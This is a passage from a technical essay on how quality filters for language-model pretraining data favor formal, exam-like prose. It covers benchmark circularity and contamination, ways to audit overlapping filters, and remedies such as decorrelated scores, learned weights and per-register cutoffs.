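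Stricter cuts generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, except with the mathematical reference set, where the strictest cuts lowered accuracy, probably because the selected pages were too specialized. But as the cuts got stricter, the models' loss on the reference text, which measures how badly they predict it, fell and then rose, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy's own questions, where it kept falling. With two of the reference sets, the strictest cuts produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

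For a model that learns its training text perfectly, the loss has two parts:

> loss on the reference text = H(reference) + KL(reference ‖ selection)

H is the unpredictability of the reference text itself, which filtering cannot change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having learned a different mix of text. It becomes large if the selection contains very little of something that the reference corpus does contain. Suppose that a reference corpus is 90% textbook prose and 10% conversational answers, and that the selection differs from it only in those proportions:

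| Conversational share of the selection | KL |
|---|---|
| 50% (unfiltered) | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.05% | 0.44 |

A moderate cut brings the selection closer to the reference corpus. A very strict cut removes nearly all the conversational answers and leaves the selection further from that corpus than the unfiltered text was. This can happen because a classifier gives low scores to the parts of its reference corpus that look like the rest of the web.

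Nait Saada and colleagues also found that filtered text can be better for training than the reference set. They needed a reference set large enough to train on without repetition, so they took the top 20% of the crawl, as scored by a classifier trained on OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. A model trained on this 20% reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same 20% as the reference set for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages by its scores reached 53.8%.

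That result undermines the common assumption that developers filter only because they lack enough reference text. But the large "reference set" was itself filtered web text, so the experiment compares a looser and a much stricter selection from the same crawl. It doesn't show that filtered web pages beat Wikipedia or books, which the researchers didn't test as reference sets.

### Removing junk or matching the test

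The researchers conclude from these results that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale. If they are right, much of the preference for a particular style is a side effect. The classifier discards the forum post about the footbridge along with the cookie notices, but the improvement would come from removing the notices. A filter that removed junk without penalizing informal prose could then keep most of the benefit.

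I think removing junk explains only part of the gains. In most of the experiments, accuracy kept improving as the cuts became very strict. Dropping the worst half of a crawl removes a lot of junk, but going from the top 10% to the top few percent mostly means choosing among readable pages, so something else must contribute to the later gains.

One possible explanation from the paper is that the embeddings of the selected pages moved closer to those of the benchmark questions as the cuts became stricter. The researchers also continued training an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on KnowledgePile, their set of scientific text. Training on the tenth with the highest classifier scores improved the model's ARC-Easy results, while training on the whole set did not. They write that such filtering "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

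A comparison with importance sampling, the approach behind DSIR, supports the same conclusion. When OpenOrca was the reference, models trained on data chosen by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. When the reference was ARC-Easy, the test itself, matching the reference closely helped, and importance sampling did better on ARC-Easy as well.

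A loose filter may raise benchmark scores mostly by removing junk, while a strict one may also raise them by selecting text that resembles the tests. A developer who stopped selecting for style would still benefit from removing junk, but might lose some of the gain that comes from resembling the tests. Whether that loss matters depends on what the tests measure.

### The circularity

Many benchmarks consist of exam questions, usually in edited expository prose. A filter that favors such prose raises the model's score by giving it more practice with the wording and layout of exams, and more of the facts they cover. Because the test is written in the same kind of prose, it cannot show whether the filter was wrong to favor it, yet the developer takes the higher score as evidence that the filter found better text.

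Some of the evidence for this is not visible in the average score. The table below breaks down two comparisons from *Nemotron-CC* by test. The middle column gives the change in score from the model trained on pages of all quality levels to the one trained on eight passes over the high-rated pages. The last column gives the change from a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, which also keeps pages rated 2, to the standard version.

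| Test | More high-rated pages | Stricter FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA (everyday concepts) | +10.4 | +4.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +6.5 | +1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | +5.9 | +3.3 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | +5.2 | +0.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | +0.7 | −1.7 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.1 | +1.2 |
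| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a description of an activity continues) | −0.4 | −4.7 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | −0.6 | −3.1 |

Scores on the science and knowledge tests rose in both comparisons, while scores on most tests about everyday situations stayed level or fell. Commonsense QA is an exception, since its questions are about ordinary life but its scores rose the most. The two versions of FineWeb-Edu have the same average, 53.2, so a developer who looked only at averages would conclude that the stricter cut changed nothing. Some of the stricter version's losses may come from repetition, because it has only about 0.2 trillion tokens of distinct text, compared with 1.1 trillion in the looser one.

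None of these tests measures register directly. HellaSwag, for example, uses video captions and how-to articles, which describe everyday activities but are not conversation. The results show that filtering can improve one ability while weakening another, which makes it more plausible that it has also weakened an untested ability.

The choice of test can also change which reference corpus looks best. *Quality Classifier Comparison*, a report from Marin, an open language-model project, compared several sets of positive examples. The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the top-scoring 20% of 42 billion tokens of web text. Wikipedia and a collection of academic papers did especially well on the project's internal evaluation. Stack Exchange did best on bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with Wikipedia close behind. The report's summary gives no scores,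 so the differences could be small. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that no reference set was best on every test.

### Hiding exam questions among web pages

*Gaperon* directly tested whether quality filters favor text that looks like a benchmark. The test used 35 benchmark questions: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 10 from GPQA (graduate-level science). Each question and its answer formed a separate document, mixed in with 99,965 ordinary web pages. Four quality classifiers then ranked all the documents.

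The DCLM classifier put all the MMLU and GSM8K documents in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark documents highly, though less consistently. *Gaperon*'s classifier, which learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favor them. The sample is small, but the result fits the classifiers' training data, since the DCLM classifier learned from questions followed by direct answers.

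Filtering can increase contamination, the presence of test questions in training text. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of web pages and the filter always ranks pages with leaked benchmark questions in that 5%, those questions become about 20 times as common in the corpus. *Gaperon* found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes DCLM text, compared with 1% for the first OLMo.

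However, leaked answers probably don't explain most of DCLM's advantage. All ten models the team tested scored higher on the matched questions than on the others, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, and OLMo 2's gap of 6.2 was ordinary. The matched questions may be easier, and some matched phrases were too general to prove a leak. *Nemotron-CC* also cites a check by the DCLM developers in which the MMLU score rose after they removed suspected leaks.

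A filter can favor exam-like text without admitting any leaked questions, and such text can raise scores even on a benchmark the model hasn't seen. In another experiment, the *Gaperon* team continued training a model on a mix that deliberately included benchmark test sets. Its score on CareQA, a medical benchmark left out of the mix, rose from 39.4 to as much as 56.3. The model may have learned how multiple-choice tests work, or picked up medical facts from the other tests.

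The gains still mean something. A model that answers more chemistry questions correctly has probably learned some chemistry, which may be what its users want. But the circularity is a reason to doubt the broader claim that the filtered text is better for everything a model has to do.

*Gaperon*'s own models show how much a model's ranking can depend on the evaluation. An 8-billion-parameter *Gaperon* model scored 52.0 on MMLU, while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 62.8. *Gaperon* also reports a test in which a larger language model judged how well several models continued the openings of scientific abstracts and other texts. The judge rated *Gaperon*'s continuations of the abstracts above those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, even though the benchmarks suggest that *Gaperon* is weaker in science.

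That test also has a circularity. A Llama model rated the pages used to train *Gaperon*'s quality filter, and a later Llama model judged the continuations, so the two may favor the same kind of prose. The team lists other possible reasons for its low benchmark scores, such as how it packed documents together and when it changed the training mix. Filtering may therefore account for only part of the difference.

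### How strict a cut should be

According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Gao found in 2021 that aggressive filtering can hurt a model and suspected Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This would make sense for a resemblance score. Across a whole crawl, the score mostly separates prose from junk, but little junk is left near the top of the ranking, so topic and style affect the score more there.

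Newer studies disagree about what share of the pages to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pages by their similarity to benchmark examples and compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%. The top 3% worked best for small amounts of computation, but keeping more pages worked better as computation grew. When the researchers instead kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best share changed much more slowly. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar experiments with quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suggest that the other study reached a different conclusion because it relied on extrapolation.

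*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests whether filtering would still help with unlimited computation. The researchers took 670 million tokens of raw crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the tokens, and the strictest, a copy of the DCLM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text, repeating the text as often as necessary. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than without filtering. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest average loss on three collections of cleaner text, one of which was FineWeb-Edu.

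The setup puts strict filters at a disadvantage. A filter that keeps 2.1% of 670 million tokens leaves only 14 million, which a training run of 100 billion tokens would repeat about 7,000 times. The researchers chose these conditions to simulate a future with plentiful computation and little new text. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes less than a millionth of that, so their result is no reason for developers to stop filtering now.

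In the experiment, adding documents with their words in random order to the raw crawl made small models worse. But with enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with most of these additions than without them. Removing junk may therefore help a large model more by saving training time than by improving what it can eventually learn.

A looser cutoff would also reduce register bias. In the earlier example of two groups half a standard deviation apart, keeping the top 3% would favor the higher-scoring group by 3.2 to 1, the top 10% by 2.4 to 1, and the top 30% by 1.8 to 1. If larger models benefit from lighter filtering, their developers could narrow the gap between registers without losing benchmark points.

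### Tests that would reveal a register cost

The three kinds of test in the experiment outlined earlier would also break the circularity. The most direct is to ask the same questions in different registers. A textbook might ask, "By what process does liquid water become vapor below its boiling point?", while a forum user might write, "how come my washing still dries when its only like 10 degrees out". Both questions are about evaporation, so a model that can answer only the textbook version has trouble with the wording rather than the science.

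Suppose that two models answered 1,000 such pairs, with these invented results:

| Training text | Textbook wording | Forum wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly filtered | 55% | 52% |
| Strictly filtered | 60% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark would include only the textbook wording, on which the model trained with the strict filter scores five points higher. But a developer building a chatbot for the general public might prefer the other model, which scores two points higher on questions worded as users might write them.

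The other two, on prediction and writing, would need only small changes to existing evaluations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* averaged the loss over a general web corpus, educational pages and machine-written text. That evaluation could also include forum threads and transcribed speech, and report the loss on each kind of text separately.

*Gaperon*'s continuation test used simple stories, financial news, book summaries and scientific abstracts, none of which resembles forum writing. The test could instead use the openings of forum threads and voice messages, and have people rather than a language model judge the results.

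## How to detect the overlap and reduce it

A team that already runs several filters can check with fairly little effort whether they penalize the same kinds of writing. It needs a sample of pages, every filter's score for each page, and people to read some of the pages the combined filters remove. Reducing the overlap is harder because the available remedies have drawbacks that mostly don't show up in benchmark scores.

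### Preparing an audit

The team should sample pages after cleaning and deduplication but before any quality filter, then score every sampled page with every filter. If the sample leaves out pages that an earlier filter would remove, the filters will look more independent than they are. Suppose three filters' scores follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. Among the top 10% of pages on one filter, the correlation between the other two is only about 0.43, because the cut has removed much of the variation they shared.

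Each page also needs labels for topic, length, register and region. Classifiers like those of Myntti and colleagues or Wettig and colleagues can supply the register. Interviews and speeches made up less than 2% of the crawl that Myntti and colleagues used, so a random sample would contain few of them. The team should instead draw a fixed number of pages from each register. With 2,000 pages per register, it can measure a pass rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. Someone should also read a hundred or so pages from each group. If the classifier labels comment spam as forum discussion, a filter that rejects the spam will look biased against forums.

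### Correlations within topic and length bands

The team starts with the rank correlation between each pair of filters across the whole sample. It then sorts the pages into cells that share a topic and a length band, such as health pages of 400 to 800 words, and averages the correlations within the cells. Finally it repeats this with cells that also share a register. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

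| Pages compared | Correlation between two filters |
|---|---|
| All pages | 0.45 |
| Same topic and length | 0.32 |
| Same topic, length and register | 0.12 |

In this example, topic and length explain some of the agreement, and most of the rest disappears when the pages share a register. Leftover usernames and menus could still be the cause, so the team should repeat the test on pages that a person has confirmed are clean.

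Filters act only at their cutoffs, so the team should also count, within each cell, how many of the pages kept by one filter are also kept by the other, and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Low overlap doesn't rule out register bias, because filters whose rejections are only weakly correlated can still produce a large gap between registers when combined.

### Removing one filter at a time

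Since the scores are already on file, the team can rerun the selection without one of the filters and list the pages this adds. It can then sort them by register and read a sample to see whether they are junk. If the combined filters keep a fixed amount of text, the added pages displace others, and the team needs to list those too.

This test can miss overlap. Suppose filters A and B each reject 4,000 of 10,000 good forum posts, with 3,800 rejected by both. Removing either filter alone brings back only the 200 posts that the other accepts, so each looks almost harmless, but removing both brings back 4,200. The team should therefore try removing every combination of filters. Three filters have seven combinations and ten have 1,023, which is manageable when nothing has to be scored again.

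The test shows which pages the stack loses, but only training can show whether a model would learn anything from them.

### Pass rates after each stage

For a stack that applies its filters in sequence, the team records what share of each register remains after every stage. Here is an invented example:

| Remaining after | Encyclopedia articles | Forum threads | Transcribed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
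| Perplexity filter | 80% | 55% | 40% |
| Wikipedia classifier | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| Educational-value classifier | 20% | 4% | 4% |

Forum threads and speech both pass at a fifth of the encyclopedia's rate, but for different reasons. The educational-value classifier passes half of the encyclopedia articles that reach it and only a fifth of the forum threads, so it accounts for most of the gap between the two. Speech falls behind the encyclopedia as much at the perplexity filter as at the educational-value classifier, so a developer who wanted to keep more speech would have to change both. For comparison, the team should run each filter alone at the same overall strictness.

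The same table by region would show whether the filters remove pages from some countries early. Reliable region labels are harder to get, because a ".com" address doesn't indicate where the writer lives. The team may have to rely on sites that describe their owners, as *AboutMe* did.

A register can also have an acceptable pass rate while the texts that pass are unrepresentative of it. For example, a filter stack could keep 20% of forum threads, all of which read like tutorials. Comparing how often "I", "you", questions and contractions appear in the threads before and after filtering would reveal this.

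### The same content in two registers

The last test builds on the rewriting experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, and can improve on its design in three ways:

1. A language model writes both an encyclopedic and a casual version of each page. If the team compared a person's forum post with a machine's rewrite, a classifier such as DCLM's, which learned partly from machine-written answers, might respond to the machine's style.
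2. The model also writes a casual version with correct spelling and punctuation. The gap between the two casual versions measures tidiness, which the team can then separate from register.
3. People check that all the versions contain the same facts and are about equally long.

The difference in score between the tidy casual version and the encyclopedic one measures how strongly a filter responds to register. In the shared-component model, this is the effect of *b*, which cannot be inferred from agreement between filters.

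The team then runs the pairs through the whole stack at its normal cutoffs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the stack might keep only the encyclopedic version of 120 and only the casual version of 30. If each filter alone, set to be as strict as the stack, produced a split closer to 90 and 45, combining them would have strengthened the preference for encyclopedic versions.

This is the only one of the four tests that holds content constant, but its texts are artificial. Model-written forum posts may exaggerate the style of real ones, and some posts, such as jokes or warnings to neighbors, have no natural encyclopedic version. The test also cannot show how often such cases occur on the web, so it works best alongside pass rates, which can. If few forum threads pass the filters but the rewritten pairs get similar scores, the cause is probably topic, length or leftover page elements, and better text extraction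 might help more than a new filter.

### Uncorrelated scores

If the audit finds that several scores measure much the same thing, a developer can replace them with new scores that do not overlap. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, do this with a method they call Orthogonal Diversity-Aware Selection, or ODiS. It has four steps:

1. A GPT model rates sample pages on eleven scales. Three concern language (coherence, conciseness, spelling), five concern knowledge (depth, richness, reasoning, educational value, practical helpfulness), and the others are difficulty, factual accuracy and completeness.
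2. Principal component analysis turns the eleven ratings into new scores called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the ratings, and no two components correlate. The first captures as much of the variation between pages as a single score can, the next captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.
3. For each of the first four components, the researchers train a small language model to predict a page's score from its text.
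4. They take the highest-scoring pages on each component, with an equal share of the token budget for each, and merge the four sets.

Most pairs of the original ratings correlated at less than 0.5 on 460,000 pages, though nearly all pairs overlapped somewhat. The paper gives FineWeb-Edu as the source. If the pages had already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, the correlations on ordinary web text are probably higher. But the number matches the roughly 460,000 unfiltered pages that Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate, and if He and colleagues used those, the correlations don't need adjusting for the filter.

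They tested the method by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens chosen from the Nemotron-CC corpus. The paper prints an average over five benchmarks, but in three rows the average does not match the individual scores, so this table also gives the recalculated figure:

| Selection | Printed average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| ODiS | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Random sample | 0.632 | 0.632 |
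| Nemotron-CC's high-quality part | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Top pages by the average of the four components | 0.586 | 0.600 |
| Random sample from a wider range by the same average | 0.637 | 0.623 |

ODiS beats random selection by about three points either way. A second run, apparently with the same settings, reached 0.656, so the lead seems larger than the variation between runs.

The comparison with averaging is weak evidence that double counting does harm. He and colleagues attribute the averaged score's poor result partly to correlation between the ratings. But that score averages the four components, which analysis had already made uncorrelated, so double counting is unlikely to explain the result. Testing for double counting would require a model trained on the top pages by the average of the eleven original ratings, which the table lacks. The experiment does support taking the best pages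 from several separate lists instead of from one combined list. The researchers found that top-scoring pages on a single list were very alike, and that the four lists overlapped by only about 2%.

The paper also describes its final step in two incompatible ways. The algorithm keeps a page if it is at the top of any one list (a union), but according to the text, a page must exceed the thresholds on all the components (an intersection). The lists overlap so little that an intersection would have discarded almost everything, so the researchers probably used the union. Anyone who implemented the rule in the text would get a very different corpus.

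The five benchmarks provide little information about register. Two are school science tests. A third is labeled Social IQA, a test about social situations, but is probably SciQ, another school science test, which is the name given in the paper's appendix. The other two are HellaSwag and PIQA.

### Why removing the repetition can leave the bias

The earlier example of three reference filters and an unrelated accuracy score shows what decorrelation can do. When the filters correlate at 0.6, the analysis produces these components:

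| Component | Share of all variation |
|---|---|
| Average of the three reference filters | 55% |
| Accuracy | 25% |
| Two sets of differences between the filters | 10% each |

A developer who fills half the corpus from the top of each of the first two lists gives accuracy equal weight. Accuracy accounted for only 13% of the variance in the plain sum of the four scores. The accurate forum answer that scored below a polished but unreliable article in that sum could now qualify on its accuracy alone.

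The first component is still the average of three filters that all reward formal prose. It correlates with formality at 0.40, just as the plain average did, and the developer has now reserved half the corpus for it. The analysis cannot separate quality from formality because both raise all three scores together. If formality dominated the filters, the first component would mostly measure register.

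Something like this may have happened in ODiS. Its first component follows knowledge quality and difficulty. The rating instructions for knowledge depth link a score of 4 out of 5 to complex sentences and a resemblance to textbooks, while the difficulty scale puts social media posts at 2 and quantum physics proofs at 5. The three language ratings are more weakly linked to the leading components, perhaps, as He and colleagues suggest, because the knowledge ratings already contain them. Training on only the top pages by the first component also gave poor results, with an average of 0.571.

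Removing the effect of formality from the scores requires information from outside them. A developer could measure each page's formality separately, estimate *b* from the rewritten pairs, and subtract *b* times formality from every score. This correction would be only as good as the measure of formality. If that measure also responded to spelling or coherence, the subtraction would also remove part of the score that reflects quality.

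### Learned weights

A developer can also leave the scores correlated and search for a way of weighting them that selects good training data. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines 25 scores this way, including hand-written rules, educational value, and likeness to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text. The researchers choose random sets of weights, select the top pages under each set, and train a small model on each selection. They then use a regression to predict a model's loss on held-out text from the weights, so they can try many more combinations without training more models. They report that the best weights improved results by 3.23% over random selection for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

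Searching for the score weights that produce the best model can correct double counting without anyone having to find it. If three scores overlap and their joint influence harms the model, the search will tend to lower their weights. But the resulting weights are hard to interpret. When two scores are nearly identical, giving all the weight to one or half to each produces nearly the same ranking, so a small weight on a score does not mean that the property it measures has little influence.

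*QuaDMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary by subject. It sorts pages into 26 domains, such as health and jobs, and combines three quality scores with different weights in each. It then ranks the pages within each domain and applies a separate cutoff to each ranking. Pages below the cutoff can still be selected, with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Each domain has three weights and four settings for the cutoff and sampling, which makes 182 numbers to tune. The researchers tuned them using 3,000 tiny models, each of which took about an hour on an H100 processor.

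Models with 530 million parameters trained on the resulting selections averaged 39.0 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for those trained on pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, 36.7 for DCLM's and 32.3 for random pages. For the 39.0 result, Liu and colleagues tuned the settings to predict a sample of OpenHermes 2.5, which is also half of the DCLM classifier's reference corpus. When they tuned the settings on benchmark training questions instead, the average rose to 39.5.

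The target therefore determines which selections score well in the search. If it consists of instructions and exam questions, the search isn't rewarded for keeping casual writing and may exclude it more efficiently than any hand-chosen weights would. If the target also contained forum threads and transcribed speech, selections that help with those would be rewarded too, though someone would still have to decide how much they count.

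The search also cannot restore text that an earlier step removed. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) learns how much text to take from each of 21 clusters of similar pages, but it uses quality classifiers to discard weak clusters before the search begins. That earlier step could discard a cluster of casual conversation.

### Broader reference corpora

The most direct remedy for a narrow standard is to change the text that the filter takes as its model. Among the baselines that Zhuang and colleagues tested are two versions of DSIR, the importance-sampling method, that differ only in the reference corpus:

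| Training text | General knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Selected to match Wikipedia | 54.9 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 43.2 |
| Selected to match books | 52.5 | 46.9 | 28.9 | 44.5 |

Matching Wikipedia helped with knowledge and hurt commonsense reasoning, while matching books did the opposite. The dialogue and storytelling in books may be part of the reason. Neither was best on everything, so a corpus chosen with both references might be more balanced, though the table does not include one.

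Training one classifier on all the references together may not work well, because a classifier can give low scores to the most web-like part of its own reference corpus. If a developer added forum threads to a set of encyclopedia articles, the threads would probably be the most web-like part. Training a separate filter on each reference and keeping the best pages from each would avoid the problem. But the developer would then need a collection of good forum threads or transcripts, and another standard for choosing them, such as the Reddit votes used for the DCLM classifier.

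A filter trained on real conversation would also let in some noise. It will accept typing errors, repetition and half-finished sentences because its examples contain them, and some spam has the same features.

### Choosing pages unlike those already chosen

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, dispense with a reference corpus. Their method turns each page into an embedding and favors pages that differ from those already in the selection. Roughly speaking, it finds the main directions in which the selected embeddings vary and records how common each one is. A candidate page's leverage score is then

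> the sum, over all directions, of (the page's share along that direction) / (how common the direction is)

with a tiny constant added to each denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose that three directions account for 75%, 24% and 1% of the selection so far. A page that lies entirely along the commonest one scores 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3. A page split evenly between the other two scores 0.5 / 0.24 + 0.5 / 0.01, or about 52. The program works through the corpus in batches of 1,024 pages, adding the highest scorers and updating the directions as it goes. This took about 3 hours for one web dataset, compared with 217 for an earlier method with a similar aim.

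The researchers kept 40% of a cleaned crawl in three different ways and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters. They also counted the pages related to programming in selections from about 30 million documents:

| Selection | Average of seven language tests | Bits per byte on code (lower is better) | Code pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 | 1,003 |
| DCLM classifier | 50.2 | 2.67 | 1,544 |
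| Leverage scores | 48.9 | 2.56 | 1,879 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the DCLM filter loses code pages. It kept 18% fewer than their own method but 54% more than random selection, so whether this is a loss depends on the comparison. Two other quality scorers, QuRater and the Dolma 3 classifier, kept 17% and 29% fewer code pages than random selection, respectively. The DCLM selection was also more varied than a random sample by the paper's own diversity measures, which counts against the idea that this filter always narrows a corpus, at least at a cutoff as mild as 40%.

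One drawback of the method is that its selection scored 1.3 points lower than the DCLM selection on the language tests. The method also doesn't measure quality, so a garbled page can score high because it is unlike anything else. The rules applied beforehand have to remove such pages.

The method also might not rescue informal writing. Code differs from prose in both subject and form, but the encyclopedia entry and the forum post about the Mill Lane footbridge share a subject, so an embedding designed to capture meaning may put them close together. The program would then treat the post as a near-repeat. A team could check for this before using the method by measuring the distance between the embeddings of the two texts in each of its rewritten pairs.

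### Many labels instead of one score

A single score doesn't show why a page failed. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a family of small language models that label each page on 18 properties. These include completeness, information density, reasoning, commercial bias, intended audience, type of content and regional relevance, and writing quality is rated separately. A developer could use the labels to select conversations that are complete, informative and free of advertising, regardless of how polished they are.

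Idahl and colleagues used the labels to audit 10,000 documents from each of the five quality levels in Nemotron-CC, which were assigned by an ensemble of classifiers. Higher levels had better writing and denser information on average, but the top level still contained some pages that were mostly marketing, carried little information or broke off partway. Evidently, a page with clear faults can get a high combined score while a sound forum post fails.

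The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, labels a million documents in about 10.3 hours on one H100 processor. At that rate, labeling the 9.7 billion documents that *Olmo 3* had left after deduplication would take about 100,000 processor-hours. The researchers have published labels for over three billion documents, so a team that uses one of the same corpora can use those labels instead of running the model.

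The labels need checking before anyone relies on them. On a test set of 3,000 documents, the model's overall agreement with Gemini 3 Pro was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, but no people labeled the test set. If both models undervalue dialect, their agreement score will not show it. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not yet tested whether filtering with the labels produces better language models.

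The categories also leave gaps. The content types include press releases, legal documents and technical standards, but not transcribed speech. A voice message has no obvious place, because a conversation needs at least two participants. The regional label records which part of the world a page is relevant to, so a guide to Kenya written in London might count as African. The label is therefore a poor indicator of where writers live.

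More labels can make stacking worse. Eleven of the properties are ordered scales, and a developer might set a low minimum on each. If formal pages pass each minimum 90% of the time and informal pages 80%, and the results are otherwise independent, 31% of formal pages will pass all eleven, compared with 9% of informal pages.

### A separate cutoff for each register or region

The simplest way to stop filters from removing a register is to rank its pages only against each other. In the earlier example of two groups half a standard deviation apart, a single cutoff for the top 10% kept 14.2% of one group and 5.8% of the other. Separate cutoffs keep 10% of each, however many filters contributed to the score.

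The additional pages come from lower in the ranking, and some of them will deserve their low scores. If each group has a million pages, separate cutoffs add 42,000 from the lower-scoring group and drop 42,000 from the other. If 30% of the added pages are junk, but only 10% of the dropped ones were, the corpus of 200,000 pages contains 8,400 more junk pages than before. A developer can reduce this number by removing spam with a dedicated filter before ranking the pages.

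Separate cutoffs depend on correct register labels, since spam that the classifier mistakes for forum discussion would compete for the share guaranteed to forums. They also don't remove the score's preference within each register. If the score rewards textbook prose, the forum threads that survive will be the ones most like a textbook. Liu and colleagues' method partly addresses this because it can weight the scores differently in each group, but its groups are subjects, not registers.

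A similar argument supports separate cutoffs for each language. Idahl and colleagues compared six European languages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus that applies the same processing to every language, and found clear differences, especially in commercial bias and information density. They conclude that one threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. CCNet had already set its perplexity cutoffs by language for a related reason. Such cutoffs equalize the share of pages kept, but not necessarily their quality. If one language's web pages contain more advertising, keeping the same share of pages from each language will let in more advertising from that language.

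The developer also has to decide how large each register's share should be. The five groups that Myntti and colleagues counted contain about 2 trillion tokens, of which 32 billion are interviews and speeches. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens drawn from those groups, proportional shares would give interviews and speeches 1.6 billion tokens. Equal shares would give them 20 billion, so the developer would have to accept more than 60% of the interviews and speeches in the crawl, with little room to reject bad transcripts.

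Proportional shares aren't neutral, because they reproduce the web's imbalance. People talk far more than they publish, and most of what they say never becomes text. Regional shares have no neutral basis either. A developer could base them on population, number of speakers or number of available pages, and each would favor different writers. Knowing the model's purpose narrows the options. For example, the developer of a voice assistant has a good reason to give speech more than 1.6%, and can test whether the larger share helps the model understand people who talk to it.
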